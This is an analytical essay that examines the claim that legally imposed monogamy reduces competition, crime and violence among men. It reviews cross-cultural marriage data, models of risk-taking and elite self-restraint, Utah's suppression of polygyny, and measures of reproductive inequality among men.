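# Imposed Monogamy as a Limit on Competition Among Men

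## The claim and its terms

Human societies differ in how many spouses a person may have. Polygyny is the marriage of one man to two or more women at the same time. Polyandry, which is rare, is the marriage of one woman to several men. Under monogamy each person has one spouse at a time. Most highly developed countries now enforce monogamy by law, which is historically unusual, and biologists, anthropologists and economists have offered several explanations. One of the most influential is that limiting every man to one wife reduces competition among men, and with it crime and violence. On this account, societies with the limit did better than their rivals, and other societies copied them.

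### The puzzle

The best-known version of this explanation comes from the cultural evolution scholars Henrich, Boyd and Richerson (2012). *The puzzle of monogamous marriage* starts from the anthropological record, in which about 85 per cent of societies permit a man to have more than one wife. In these societies, wealth, status and noble birth bring a man more wives, and the rulers of early empires kept harems of a hundred women or more. Rising inequality ought therefore to have produced more polygyny. Yet some of the largest and most unequal societies in history forbade it, and the ban has since spread across most of the world. Japan prohibited polygyny in 1880, China in 1953, India in 1955 and Nepal in 1963. The ban is even more puzzling because the men who shaped the laws were often those with the most to gain from having several wives.

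In theory, inequality among men should favour polygyny. Suppose a rich man owns twelve hectares of land and a poor man four. The rich man's second wife would have the use of six hectares, while the poor man's only wife would have four. If land were all that mattered to a woman, or to the parents arranging the match, she would do better to share the rich husband. Biologists call the gap in wealth at which sharing becomes the better choice the polygyny threshold, and the more men differ in wealth, the more often a match should cross it. But Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny*, point out that polygyny became less common as societies moved from horticulture, in which land is plentiful and labour scarce, to agriculture, in which land is scarce. This happened even though agricultural societies depend more on material wealth and divide it less equally. They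 call this the polygyny paradox.

### What the counts measure

The figure of 85 per cent comes from the Ethnographic Atlas, a database that the anthropologist George Peter Murdock began publishing in 1962. It now has marriage data for 1,231 societies: 186 with monogamy, 453 with occasional polygyny, 588 with frequent polygyny and 4 with polyandry. Many of these societies are offshoots of one another, so a custom can look common because one ancestral people spread and split. To reduce this problem, Murdock and Douglas White compiled the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a smaller set of 186 well-described societies chosen to have as few historical ties as possible. (The Atlas's count of 186 monogamous societies is a coincidence.) In *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*, Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2025) report that 153 societies in this sample are polygynous (82 per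 cent), 31 monogamous and 2 polyandrous.

Both counts treat a society as one unit regardless of its population, and both classify it as polygynous no matter how few of its men have a second wife. Most marriages in these societies have one wife. Schacht and Kramer (2019) report in *Are We Monogamous?* that among the Savanna Pumé, hunter-gatherers of South America, 11 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women are in a polygynous marriage at some point in their lives. They find that one-wife marriages also predominate in small-scale polygynous societies generally.

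Most husbands in polygynous societies have only one wife, partly because few men have the wealth or standing to attract a second. The other reason is arithmetic. If ten men have two wives each in a society with 100 married women, the remaining 80 women each have a husband to themselves, so 80 of the 90 husbands have one wife. Anthropologists would still class this society as polygynous. The majority can be much smaller than this. In the Gambia in 2019, more than 45 per cent of children under five lived in a polygynous household, and in 60 of the 176 societies with usable observations in the cross-cultural sample, more than a fifth of men had several wives.

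The monogamous column needs the same care, because it mixes societies that forbid a second wife with societies where nobody happens to have one. White went back to the ethnographies to separate rules from practice, and found statements about the rule for 183 societies:

| Rule on number of wives | Societies |
| --- | --- |
| Monogamy prescribed | 27 |
| Monogamy preferred, with some polygyny | 32 |
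| Polygyny for exceptional men, such as leaders or skilled hunters | 45 |
| Polygyny for men of wealth or noble birth | 33 |
| Polygyny preferred for most men | 46 |

About one society in seven prescribed monogamy under this coding. The true share is probably lower. White cautioned that some of the descriptions may report what people usually did rather than what they had to do, so Henrich and colleagues treat the figure as an upper bound.

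### Rules, marriages and mating

This distinction gives two kinds of monogamy, whose names the economist Ingela Alger traces to the biologist Richard Alexander. Ecologically imposed monogamy exists because no man is rich or powerful enough to attract a second wife. The usual example is small foraging groups in harsh environments, some of which also have strong sharing norms that keep any one man from gaining much more than the others. Socially imposed monogamy exists because of a rule, even where some men could afford more wives. It is called normative monogamy when the rule applies to everyone and other people enforce it through law or custom.

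Evidence for the effects of imposed monogamy has to come from societies that impose it. A peaceful band of foragers in which every man has one wife is no evidence for the benefits of banning polygyny, because it had no polygyny to ban. Some societies that did have a rule are also awkward cases. In ancient Egypt and Babylon, nobles could have several wives while commoners could have only one. Henrich and colleagues count such arrangements as socially imposed monogamy, but a rule that exempts the richest men does little to limit them.

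A marriage rule also differs from a mating pattern. Marriage is a status that a community defines and polices, including expectations about property, work, sex and children. Mating concerns who has sex, and children, with whom. Most Roman emperors had one wife and many sexual partners. Only 23 per cent of societies in the cross-cultural sample strongly condemn extramarital sex by husbands, while 89 per cent condemn it by wives. Still, the evidence on paternity suggests that marriage rules do affect reproduction. Schacht and Kramer report estimates that between 0 and 11 per cent of children, depending on the society, have a biological father other than the presumed one, with median values between 1.7 and 3.3 per cent. Among birds that live in pairs, the rate often exceeds 20 per cent. In nineteenth-century Europe, births outside marriage were too few to matter demographically, though many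 adults married late or never.

Human reproduction is closer to monogamy than counts of marriage rules suggest. The anthropologist Mark Dyble compared the proportions of full and half siblings across mammals and arrived at 66 per cent full siblings for humans, as reported in SciTechDaily's *Humans Rank Between Meerkats and Beavers in the Monogamy “League Table”*. His human data came from ancient burial sites and 94 societies, so the figure averages very different marriage systems and cannot isolate the effect of any rule.

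The one-spouse rule allows serial monogamy, in which a person marries, divorces and marries again. Henrich and colleagues argue that this does not add to the number of unmarried men, because a man must give up one wife before he takes another. This is true at any given moment, but over a lifetime a rich man who remarries younger women can still have children with several wives while another man has none, so the rule limits the rich man less than it appears to.

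The argument depends on reproductive skew, which is how unequally offspring are distributed among the members of one sex, in this case men. Ten men who father three children each have no skew. If instead one fathers fifteen, five father three each and four father none, the total is still thirty but the skew is large. Humans are fairly equal by mammalian standards. Using data from 90 human societies and 49 mammal species, Ross and colleagues (2023) found that men and women differ less in reproductive inequality than the two sexes do in most other mammals. They attribute this mainly to how heavily human children depend on care from both parents, and partly to institutions that support monogamy and the limited extent of polygyny where people practise it. So low skew in a society does not by itself show that a marriage rule produced it.

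### The claim as a chain

The explanation from male competition has four links:

1. A limit on wives makes men's reproduction more equal.
2. With the limit in place, fewer men stay unmarried.
3. Fewer unmarried men means less crime and violence.
4. The rule spread because of that benefit.

Henrich and colleagues reason that, in evolutionary terms, the difference between having no long-term mate and having one is very large. A man who expects to remain without a mate has little to lose from theft, raiding or fighting over status, and much to gain if he succeeds. Men near the top also have reason to take risks as long as a higher rank brings more wives. A limit of one wife removes much of the reward for high rank and leaves more women for the men at the bottom, so caution and patience become the better strategy for both groups.

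Each link can fail without the others. A ban on polygyny could make men's reproduction more equal without reducing the number of bachelors, if the society had enough women for every man to marry even with polygyny. Marriage could make individual men less violent even if polygyny leaves hardly any of them single. Every link up to lower crime could also hold in a society that adopted monogamy for an unrelated reason, but the lower crime would not explain how the rule arose.

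The claim about the rule's spread depends on cultural group selection, meaning the spread of customs because the groups that hold them outcompete, outgrow or are copied by other groups. Customs can spread this way through war, but Henrich and colleagues think the copying of successful societies may have been especially important for monogamy. The idea is appealing because the rule limits how many wives powerful men can have, so their individual interests explain it poorly, whereas a benefit to the whole society could sustain it. Henrich and colleagues restrict this part of the theory to very complex societies, with developed commerce, a division of labour and standing armies. They suggest that polygyny may be an advantage for groups that live by raiding, since it gives young men a motive to fight. The restriction is plausible, but it means that a small-scale society that thrives with polygyny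 is no longer evidence against the theory.

Their definitions also affect what the evidence can show. They use "normative monogamy" to mean the full set of modern marriage norms, including the rules on divorce and inheritance. If countries with these norms have less crime, the limit on the number of wives may or may not be the cause. They use "polygyny" to mean the general form, in which a man may choose any additional wife. In sororal polygyny, common in the Americas, he is expected to marry his wife's sisters or cousins.

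### The main positions

Alexander made the argument for social peace in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), before Henrich and colleagues did. He described a rule against polygyny as “a way of leveling the reproductive opportunities of men”, a phrase that appears in the 2022 review *Integrating economic and evolutionary approaches to polygynous marriage*, and he expected the rule to increase cooperation among men. Henrich and colleagues developed the argument into predictions about crime, household life and economic growth, and collected evidence for each.

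The main rival explanation is that monogamy limits the number of legitimate heirs and so keeps an estate, especially farmland, from being split into pieces too small to be worth much, which can suit even a very rich man. The anthropologist Laura Fortunato and the biologist Marco Archetti developed an evolutionary model along these lines in 2010. Šaffa, Jaeggi, Zrzavý and Duda (2026) compared the two explanations across nearly 200 societies and favored inheritance, according to the University of South Bohemia's *Monogamy evolved because of competition over inherited wealth, not to stabilize societies*.

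Gaddy and colleagues dispute a different part of the social-peace explanation, concluding from census records that polygyny does not generally leave large numbers of men unmarried. Deng (2026) replies in *Polygyny’s marriage squeeze is real but temporary* that it does make young men wait longer to marry. Fortunato is an author of both the inheritance model and the census study, but neither argument depends on the other.

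The explanations from peace and from property don't strictly exclude each other either. Landed families could have adopted monogamy to protect their estates, and the rule could then have spread further because it made societies calmer. Ross and colleagues list other proposals: a decline in women's contribution to production, power relations among men, and the risk of disease.

In their 2012 paper, Henrich and colleagues argue that normative monogamy not only lowers crime but also narrows the age gap between spouses, lowers fertility, reduces inequality between the sexes and conflict within households, improves children's survival, and raises savings and income per person. Several of these other claims are disputed, and Gaddy and colleagues cite work suggesting that confounding factors may account for the links between polygyny and both poor child health and violence by husbands. None of these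 other claims bears directly on whether a limit on wives reduces competition among men. Henrich and his co-authors concede that greater equality between the sexes and calmer households may have spread as by-products of a rule that succeeded because it cut crime.

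## Models of how a limit on wives could lower competition

The idea that a limit on wives reduces crime depends on the claim that men take more risks when higher rank brings many more wives. Henrich and colleagues illustrate how polygyny ties wives to rank with an imaginary society of 20 men and 20 women. The top-ranked man has four wives, the second has three, the third to fifth have two each, and the sixth to twelfth have one each. The eight lowest-ranked men have none.

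### Steep payoffs and risk

A payoff gradient is how much more a person gains by ranking higher. To see how it affects risk-taking, suppose a man in this society can make a wager, such as joining a raid, that moves him five places up or down with equal chance. The man in thirteenth place has no wife, so he should accept. Losing would leave him no worse off, and winning would move him to eighth place and give him a wife. The man in twelfth place has one wife and should refuse, because he would still have one if he won and would have none if he lost. The wager is attractive to the man in sixth place, who would have four wives if he won and still have one if he lost.

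Taking risks therefore benefits men just below the cut-off for marriage and men within reach of the top. Men who have only just secured a wife do best to be careful. If every man has one wife whatever his rank, nobody gains by taking risks, so even a small danger of injury is reason enough to avoid them.

Henrich and colleagues extend this reasoning to patience. A man who expects never to marry has little reason to save or plan, so he should prefer a small gain now to a larger one later. They also expect men near the top of society to make risky bids for political power in the hope of acquiring harems. As preliminary support, they cite experiments in which prisoners risked larger financial penalties than students did, and smokers and drug addicts cared less about future rewards than control groups. These results show that people who break the law or abuse drugs tend to be less cautious, but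 not that poor marriage prospects are the cause.

The wagers in the imaginary society don't produce any more wives, so when one man moves up, others move down, and the group loses whatever the men lose in injuries and wasted effort. *Integrating economic and evolutionary approaches to polygynous marriage*, by the economists Siwan Anderson and Chris Bidner, describes a nonviolent version of this waste, from a model by Francesconi, Ghiglino and Perry. In the model, unmarried men have no wife to guard, so they put their effort into affairs with other men's wives, and husbands respond by spending more effort on guarding. Monogamy reduces both. The low rates of mistaken paternity in most societies cannot settle whether the model is right, because successful guarding would also keep them low. It would be better evidence against the model if husbands in polygynous societies spent no more effort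 on guarding than husbands elsewhere.

### Tournament theory

Economists reached the same result about risk through tournament theory, which studies contests where the reward depends on rank, not absolute performance. Suppose two people compete, the winner gets a larger prize than the loser, and one contestant is two points behind. Luck will change the gap by a random amount. If that amount follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the trailing contestant has about a 2 per cent chance of catching up. A riskier strategy that raises the standard deviation to four points gives him about a 31 per cent chance, even though it does not raise his average score.

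Switching to the risky strategy is worth about 0.29 × (W − L) to him. If it could also harm him, for example through injury, he should switch whenever 0.29 × (W − L) exceeds the expected harm. A larger gap between the prizes therefore justifies greater risks.

The leader would prefer a steady contest, because his chance of winning falls from 98 to 69 per cent when his rival gambles. But Henrich and colleagues report that in these models, when the gaps between prizes are large, a leader often needs a somewhat riskier strategy too, since he knows those behind him will take big risks. In laboratory contests, players who were behind chose the risky option more often, except when the outcomes of the risky choices were highly correlated. This exception fits the theory, because a gamble that succeeds or fails for both players together does little to close the gap.

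Henrich and colleagues also cite field studies from finance and sport. Mutual fund managers whose funds trailed others in their category at mid-year moved into riskier portfolios, compared with managers who had done well in the first half. A fund's ranking affects how much new money it attracts, which affects the manager's pay. Motor races with a larger spread among the prizes had more accidents, which Henrich and colleagues treat as a sign of drivers taking risks that fail.

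The fund study supports the claim that people who are behind take more risks, and the racing study supports the claim that steeper prizes increase risk. Both settings differ from competition for wives. Fund managers gamble mostly with their investors' money, while a man who goes on a raid can lose his life. Races with steeper prizes may also have more accidents for other reasons, such as attracting faster drivers. I think the two studies give good reason to believe that people respond to rewards for rank, but only weak evidence about how much of men's violence comes from competition for wives.

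The payoff argument depends on the assumptions that rank determines a man's marriage prospects, that risk-taking can raise his rank, and that men respond to the difference in prospects. Where rank comes from birth, theft or fighting can do little to raise it, so under this argument a limit on wives should have less effect. It would count against the argument if low-ranked men in strongly polygynous societies took no more risks than similar men elsewhere, or if men who were sure of a wife were just as violent as men who were not.

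### A worked gamble

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a low-ranked man can play safe or gamble. If he gambles, he has a 0.3 chance of winning, a 0.3 chance of losing but keeping the same prospects as if he had played safe, and a 0.4 chance of dying. Under polygyny he can expect 0.1 wives if he plays safe and 2 if he wins. Gambling gives him an expected 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.63 wives, so he should gamble. Under monogamy he can expect 0.95 wives if he plays safe and 1 if he wins. Gambling gives him an expected 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.585 wives, so he should play safe.

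Monogamy changes both the prize and the safe option in this example. The table also shows what happens when only one of them changes.

| Situation | Wives if he plays safe | Wives if he wins | Expected wives from gambling | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polygyny | 0.1 | 2 | 0.63 | Gamble |
| Monogamy | 0.95 | 1 | 0.585 | Play safe |
| Smaller prize only | 0.1 | 1 | 0.33 | Gamble |
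| Better safe prospects only | 0.95 | 2 | 0.885 | Play safe |

With these odds, the man should gamble whenever his safe prospects are worth less than about 43 per cent of the prize. If he can expect only 0.1 wives by playing safe, the prize would have to fall below about 0.23 wives before he stopped gambling. A limit of one wife cannot reduce the prize that far, so it ends the gamble more by improving the low-ranked man's safe prospects than by shrinking the prize.

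That conclusion depends on how deadly the gamble is. Suppose the chance of death is 0.05 and the chance of harmless failure is 0.65, which might fit theft better than raiding. A man who expects 0.95 wives if he plays safe now expects 1.22 from gambling to win two, so good prospects alone no longer deter him. If he can win only one wife, he expects 0.92 from gambling and does slightly better to play safe. For less dangerous offences, the smaller prize can also help deter men.

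A limit on wives matters most for men who already have a wife. Under polygyny, a high-ranked man who can keep his one wife or gamble at the original odds for four should gamble, because the gamble is worth 1.5 wives to him. Under monogamy, he could win only the one wife he already has, so the gamble is worth 0.6.

For the man at the bottom, however, the result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1, which assumes that polygyny leaves many men without wives. Gaddy and colleagues dispute this assumption. If most low-ranked men in polygynous societies eventually marry, their safe prospects over a lifetime are much better than 0.1, and a ban on polygyny would improve them less.

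### Why powerful men might accept the limit

A limit on wives can deprive powerful men of more than additional wives. When the economist Michèle Tertilt simulated a ban on polygyny in sub-Saharan Africa, older men had the most to lose, partly because the ban lowered the bride price they received for their daughters and other female relatives. If inheritance or disease explains the limit, a man has reasons to limit his own marriages whether or not the limit makes other men less competitive. An explanation based on male competition has to show what powerful men gain when men in general compete less.

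Alexander argued that leaders gain cooperation by levelling men's chances of having children. A leader who needs other men to fight or work for the group may therefore do better with one wife and a united group than with many wives and resentful followers. De la Croix and Mariani (2015), in *From Polygyny to Serial Monogamy*, class this kind of explanation as male compromise.

The argument assumes that each powerful man gains enough from the group's success to make up for the wives he gives up. But each would do even better if he kept his extra wives while the others gave up theirs, so the rule needs some way to bind the men with the most power to break it. Anderson and Bidner raise a related problem. The men who gain from a rule could promise to compensate those who lose, but if the rule also shifts power towards the winners, nobody can make them keep the promise afterwards. The losers,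 if they are strong enough, may therefore block a rule that would benefit the group as a whole.

If limiting wives helps men cooperate, as Alexander argued, it should be most valuable to groups that face dangerous neighbours. It would count against the argument if such groups limited wives no more than others did, or if polygynous groups cooperated just as well in war. Some existing evidence already fits the argument poorly. Cross-cultural work cited by Henrich and colleagues finds that polygynous societies engage in more warfare, often to capture women. Henrich and colleagues can accommodate this finding because they restrict the benefits of monogamy to very complex societies, but Alexander's basic reasoning about cooperation gives no obvious reason for that restriction.

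### Lagerlöf's model of revolt

In *Pacifying Monogamy* (2010), a model by the economist Nils-Petter Lagerlöf, an elite has reason to limit its own wives even without an outside enemy. The elite holds a disproportionate share of the resources, and a larger group of other men can rebel and seize them. Because the elite is rich, it also has many of the women, so some of the other men have no wife and a lot to gain from a revolt. By limiting its own wives, the elite makes revolt less attractive and so protects its position. An earlier version, *Pacifying monogamy* (2008), has a single ruler instead of an elite. The limit applies to him and to anyone who ousts him, and it emerges as the population grows.

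An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose an elite man with four wives has a 60 per cent chance of losing everything in a revolt, so he can expect to keep 1.6 wives. A limit of two wives that cut the risk to 10 per cent would leave him with 1.8, and a limit of one that cut it to 2 per cent would leave him with 0.98. The elite should therefore choose a limit of two, which is still polygyny. Now suppose that in a more unequal society the risk is 90 per cent with four wives, 60 per cent with two and 5 per cent with one. He can then expect to keep 0.4, 0.8 and 0.95 wives respectively, so strict monogamy becomes the best choice. In Lagerlöf's model, too, the elite wants a stricter limit on itself when society is more unequal.

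The example also shows why the elite needs a rule. If one man in the first society gives up two of his four wives while the rest of the elite keep theirs, the risk of revolt stays close to 60 per cent, and he can expect only 0.8 wives. If everyone else obeys the limit of two and he secretly keeps four, he can expect 3.6. Each man therefore does worse by choosing to limit himself, even though all of them gain if everyone is limited.

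A limit on wives does more to prevent revolt if it would also bind the rebels. If a successful rebel can take as many wives as he likes, men still have much to gain from revolt even when the current elite is monogamous. In Lagerlöf's model, an elite that can make the limit outlast its own rule accepts a stricter one than an elite that cannot. He speculates that the Church in Europe may have made the limit last, and Anderson and Bidner suggest that a religious limit would last if a new elite found it hard to change the country's faith.

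In Anderson and Bidner's full model, one possible reason for the elite to limit wives rather than give the other men land or money is that these resources could help the other men mount a successful rebellion. The anthropologist Laura Betzig suggests that industrialisation made rulers more dependent on workers, which led them to concede more equal access to wives. Anderson and Bidner argue that her account also needs to explain why higher wages would not have been enough.

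Lagerlöf's model assumes a united elite and a threat from below. Krieger and Renner (2020), in *Polygyny, Inequality, and Social Unrest*, propose that polygyny can also cause unrest through inequality within elite families, whose dependent members have unequal claims to resources and inheritance. If most revolts began with disappointed sons and brothers of powerful men, giving wives to poor men would do little to prevent them.

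Some historical facts fit the model badly. The model links greater inequality to stricter limits, yet the rulers of early empires had both extreme wealth and the largest harems. Lagerlöf could reply that a ruler with a strong enough army has little to fear from a revolt, but then a test of the model would need to measure both inequality and how easily ordinary men could rebel. Ancient Egypt and Babylon exempted nobles from their marriage rules, which is also the opposite of what the model predicts. The most direct evidence against the model would be a record of elites adopting monogamy when they faced no serious threat of revolt, or of revolts continuing at the same rate after they adopted it.

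De la Croix and Mariani's own model leads to a different prediction because political support decides the rule. According to the summary in Alger (2020), *Monogamy*, support for polygyny in their model declines as the share of poor people in the society falls. Evidence on whether bans followed growing inequality or shrinking poverty could therefore help to choose between the two models.

### Alger's model of competitiveness

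The models above assume that a man would have more wives if he could. Alger (2021) questions this assumption in *On the evolution of male competitiveness*. In the model, men differ in how willing they are to compete, and sons inherit this trait from their fathers. The model pairs men at random, with as many women as men. If neither man in a pair is competitive, each settles down with one woman. If at least one of them competes, one man wins and takes the other's share of the women as well. The competition may also affect the winner's productive resources, such as land.

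Each household then tries to raise as many surviving children as possible. A child's chance of surviving to maturity is

(1 − bn) × P^λ × C^σ × (ρG + H)^τ

where n is the number of children its mother has borne and b measures the physical toll of each birth. P is protection from the father, C is care from the mother, and G and H are food from the mother and the father. The number ρ measures the value of the mother's food relative to the father's, and the exponents λ, σ and τ measure how much protection, care and food matter in that environment. Since the terms multiply, a child with no protection, no care or no food dies.

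A father has to divide the food he provides among his children, but he can protect several children from predators with little more effort than it takes to protect one. Where he has to provide a lot of food, a second wife may leave him with fewer surviving children than he would have had with one wife, because the same supply has to feed more children. A second wife increases his number of surviving children where women can feed the children themselves.

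In a simplified example with invented numbers, men are either peaceful or competitive, and a man with one wife raises 3 children. Where fathers must provide food, a man with two wives raises 2.5. A competitive man in a peaceful population would win a second wife but have fewer children than his neighbours, so the trait would not spread. Where food is plentiful, a man with two wives raises 5. The competitive man then has more children than his neighbours, and competitive men eventually replace peaceful ones.

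A population of competitive men is harder to change. Each man wins half his contests, so he averages 1.25 children where food is scarce and 2.5 where it is plentiful. A rare peaceful man loses his mate to a competitive rival almost every time and has no children. In this setting, the highest degree of competitiveness is stable in every environment, even where all the men would have more children if they stopped fighting.

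Relatedness can change that. Our ancestors lived in small groups with limited migration, so a man with an unusual trait was more likely than chance to meet relatives who shared it. If two peaceful men meet, both keep their wives. With the invented numbers, a peaceful man has more children on average than a competitive one if his chance of meeting another peaceful man is above 42 per cent where food is scarce, or 83 per cent where it is plentiful. The thresholds differ in Alger's full model, but the reason is the same. Polygyny lowers the average number of surviving children, and related men can avoid that loss if they refrain from competing.

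Alger concludes that competition among men for wives is compatible with natural selection only if three conditions hold together:

1. The environment is generous enough that fathers provide little or no food for their children.
2. Competing does not cost the winner too much of his productive resources, for instance through injury.
3. The men who compete are not too closely related.

If the winner also takes the loser's land, competition pays better and peace is harder to sustain.

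The model assumes that women control their own fertility, that spouses are faithful, that the sex ratio is balanced and that parents do not pass wealth to their children. Alger verified that the results hold when women can choose their husbands after the contest. The assumption about fertility is more important, because the trade-off disappears if a man can have children with some wives and use the labour of others to feed them. The model also leaves out inherited wealth, which is the main element of the rival explanation of monogamy.

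It would count against the model if men who provide much of their children's food still had more surviving children when they took a second wife, with no increase in their resources. Henrich and colleagues report data on nineteenth-century Mormons that come close to testing this. The data cover 45 wealthy household heads, who had 3.2 wives on average, and 45 poor ones, who had 1.4. Fewer children per wife survived to age 15 in the wealthy households (about 5.5) than in the poor ones (6.9), as the trade-off would suggest. But the wealthy men still had significantly more children in total. They also had more than ten times the wealth, so the comparison cannot show whether a man with the same resources would have more surviving children if he took an extra wife.

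Alger's 2020 version explicitly concerns ecologically imposed monogamy, so it does not model how a law reduces competition. Alger argues that the conditions that favour competition for wives may rarely have occurred together in human history, in which case many men would have had one wife even without a law. But she also finds that peace and intense competition can both be stable in the same environment. Where fathers have to provide food, an enforced limit might therefore move a society from intense competition to peace, and most men would then have no reason to go back. Alger does not model this shift, and it would not last without constant enforcement where food is plentiful, because a man with two wives would still have more children there.

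## Measured inequality in reproduction among men

Researchers can use genealogies to test whether a limit on wives makes men's reproduction more equal, which is the first step in the argument from male competition. The usual measure is Im/If, where Im (for men) and If (for women) are each the variance in lifetime number of children divided by the square of the mean.

Suppose a community has four men and four women, and the women have five, four, two and one children. One man marries both the woman with five children and the woman with one. Two men have one wife each, and the fourth man never marries.

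| Group | Children of each person | Mean | Variance | Variance ÷ mean squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.28 |
| Men, if one has two wives | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Men, if each has one wife | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.28 |

Im/If, which compares reproductive inequality among men with that among women, is 2 with polygyny and 1 with one wife each. A ratio of 1 means only that men are as unequal as women, and in this example one man still has five times as many children as another. The ratio can also fall without any change among men. If Im stays at 0.5 while If rises from 0.25 to 0.4, Im/If falls from 2 to 1.25.

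Women serve as the baseline because of an idea that Brown (2009) traces to the geneticist Bateman. He concluded from fruit flies that a female's number of offspring depends mainly on how many eggs she can produce, and a male's on how many females he mates with. If so, any inequality among men beyond that among women comes from differences in their number of mates. *Bateman’s Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography* (Borgerhoff Mulder 2024) describes a continuing debate among biologists over whether Bateman's conclusion is right.

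Krakauer (2011) describes a related dispute about whether variance is a good measure of sexual selection. Critics prefer to measure how a particular trait affects success. Their objection matters here because luck also produces variance. If a lottery had decided which man got the second wife in the example, Im/If would still be 2, although nobody had competed for her.

### The suppression of polygyny in Utah

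Utah is the closest thing to an experiment because the limit on wives came from outside the community. *Marriage and Redemption* (Phipps, 2009) follows the campaign against polygamy from the Morrill Anti-Bigamy Act of 1862, which banned it in the US territories, through a failed bill in 1870 to the legislation of 1887. In 1879 the Supreme Court held in *Reynolds v. United States* that religious liberty did not protect polygamy. According to the New-York Historical Society, the Edmunds Act of 1882 made polygamy a felony and took civil rights from convicted polygamists. The Edmunds–Tucker Act of 1887 lengthened jail terms, dissolved the Mormon Church as a corporation and confiscated its property. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, agreed to obey the law.

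*Mating system change reduces the strength of sexual selection* (Moorad, Promislow and colleagues, 2011) covers Utahns born between 1830 and 1894. Live Science's *Polygamy Good for Men, Bad for Women* reports that almost 18 per cent of married men born in 1833 had several wives, compared with less than 1 per cent of those born a few decades later. Citing the study, Henrich and colleagues report that Im/If started at 2.4, fell to 1.17 and levelled off.

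The figure of 2.4 is dated to 1830, but that is a year of birth. A man born in 1830 was 32 when Congress passed the Morrill Act and 52 when it passed the Edmunds Act, so he probably did most of his marrying before serious enforcement began. A man born in 1860 was 22 when the Edmunds Act passed and 30 when the Church publicly gave up plural marriage. The timing is consistent with the law having had an effect, but comparing the earliest and latest births cannot show which law mattered most.

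The reward for an extra wife also shrank, which in the competition models means a less steep payoff gradient. Collins (2013), in *Sexual selection on the American frontier*, reports that each additional mate brought a man 5.87 more children at the start of the period and 1.92 at the end. Early polygynists had children at a faster rate and over more years than other men, and Moorad and colleagues attribute about half of the advantage to each. By the end of the period, most additional wives came through remarriage, which lengthened a man's reproductive life but lowered the rate at which he had children.

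It is less certain how much of the decline came from the law. Michael Wade, a co-author of the study, told Live Science that apart from the mating system "nothing else changes", but Henrich and colleagues say the Utah figures cannot isolate the effect of imposed monogamy because many other historical processes were under way. Their caution is better founded. *A demographic transition altered the strength of selection for fitness* (Moorad, 2013) found that a demographic transition in nineteenth-century Utah, a shift to longer lives and smaller families, changed how survival and fertility at each age affected women's reproductive success.

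Smaller families can lower Im/If with no change in marriage. When births happen purely by chance, the variance equals the mean, so chance adds 1 divided by the mean to both Im and If. In a hypothetical population, lasting differences between people contribute 0.3 to Im and 0.1 to If. With an average of eight children, chance adds 0.125 to each and the ratio is 1.89. With an average of four, chance adds 0.25 to each and the ratio is 1.57, about a third of the way from 1.89 to 1.

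That is unlikely to be the whole explanation in Utah. Nearly a fifth of husbands had several wives, and each extra wife meant almost six more children, so the near-disappearance of polygyny must have made men's reproduction more equal. The records are good evidence that it did, but weaker evidence of how much.

### The claim that competition is 6.4 times greater

Henrich and colleagues describe the change from 2.4 to 1.17 as a more than eightfold fall, but the ratio only halved. The larger figure comes from subtracting 1 from each value before dividing (1.40 / 0.17 = 8.2). Moorad and colleagues, using a different index, estimated that the strength of sexual selection fell by 58 per cent.

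Subtracting 1 is defensible if women's inequality is the baseline, because the remainder then measures how far men's inequality exceeds it. But the ratio of the earlier remainder to the later one becomes very large when the later one is close to zero. If the later Utah figure had been 1.10, the same method would give a 14-fold fall, and if it had been 1.25, a 5.6-fold fall.

The same subtraction lies behind a second figure. Henrich and colleagues compared 18 societies, in groups of 12 and 6 according to whether they had norms and institutions for monogamy. They concluded that opportunities for competition over mates are 6.4 times greater in societies without normative monogamy. These are the individual values they quote, with the remainder added:

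| Population | Im/If | Im/If minus 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dogon, Mali | 2.47 | 1.47 |
| Utah, early births | 2.4 | 1.40 |
| Arabs in Chad | 2.28 | 1.28 |
| Yanomamo, Venezuela | 2.11 | 1.11 |
| Contemporary Americans | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Utah, late births | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| Finland, 1745–1900 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

Their chart of the two group averages confirms that 6.4 cannot be a plain ratio. Its axis ends at 3.0, so the average without normative monogamy is at most 3.0. A plain ratio of 6.4 would then put the monogamous average at 0.47 or less, well below even the Finnish figure. The numbers fit if 1 is first subtracted from each average. For example, averages of 1.2 with normative monogamy and 2.28 without it would give 6.4.

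The axis also limits how far apart the groups can be. If the remainders differ by a factor of 6.4 and the higher average Im/If is at most 3.0, the lower average is at most 1.31, and the ratio between the averages is at most 2.3. The two groups therefore differ in Im/If by roughly a factor of two. That is still substantial, but one group has only six societies, and the Finnish remainder is negative, which makes no sense as an amount of competition.

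### Ninety societies and 49 other mammals

A much larger comparison gives less support to the idea that the rule itself makes men equal. Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, assembled reproductive records for 80,223 people in 90 societies, and for 49 species of wild mammal. They measured reproductive inequality with an index called M, which corrects for chance, family size and age. M is zero when offspring are distributed as they would be by chance among people with equal prospects, and positive when they are distributed more unequally. The correction for age is needed because a man of 25 with one child may end up with as many as a man of 60 who has six.

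Researchers sorted the societies into 43 that mandate monogamy, 33 that tolerate polygyny but rarely practise it, and 14 where polygyny is normal. They expected reproductive skew among men to be lower in the societies that mandate monogamy, but it was not significantly lower. Societies that tolerate rare polygyny had almost the same skew as those that forbid it, among both men and women.

The gap between the sexes in reproductive inequality was 0.13 wider where polygyny was normal than where a rule imposed monogamy (89 per cent credible interval 0.05 to 0.20, on a square-root version of M). But Ross and colleagues found that greater inequality among monogamous women contributed as much to this pattern as reduced inequality among monogamous men. When inequality among women rises, Im/If can fall without men becoming more equal, and this may account for part of the difference in the comparison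 of 18 societies. Monogamous women may be more unequal because they cannot share a rich husband and have to compete for one, for instance through dowries, and those who lose have fewer resources for their children.

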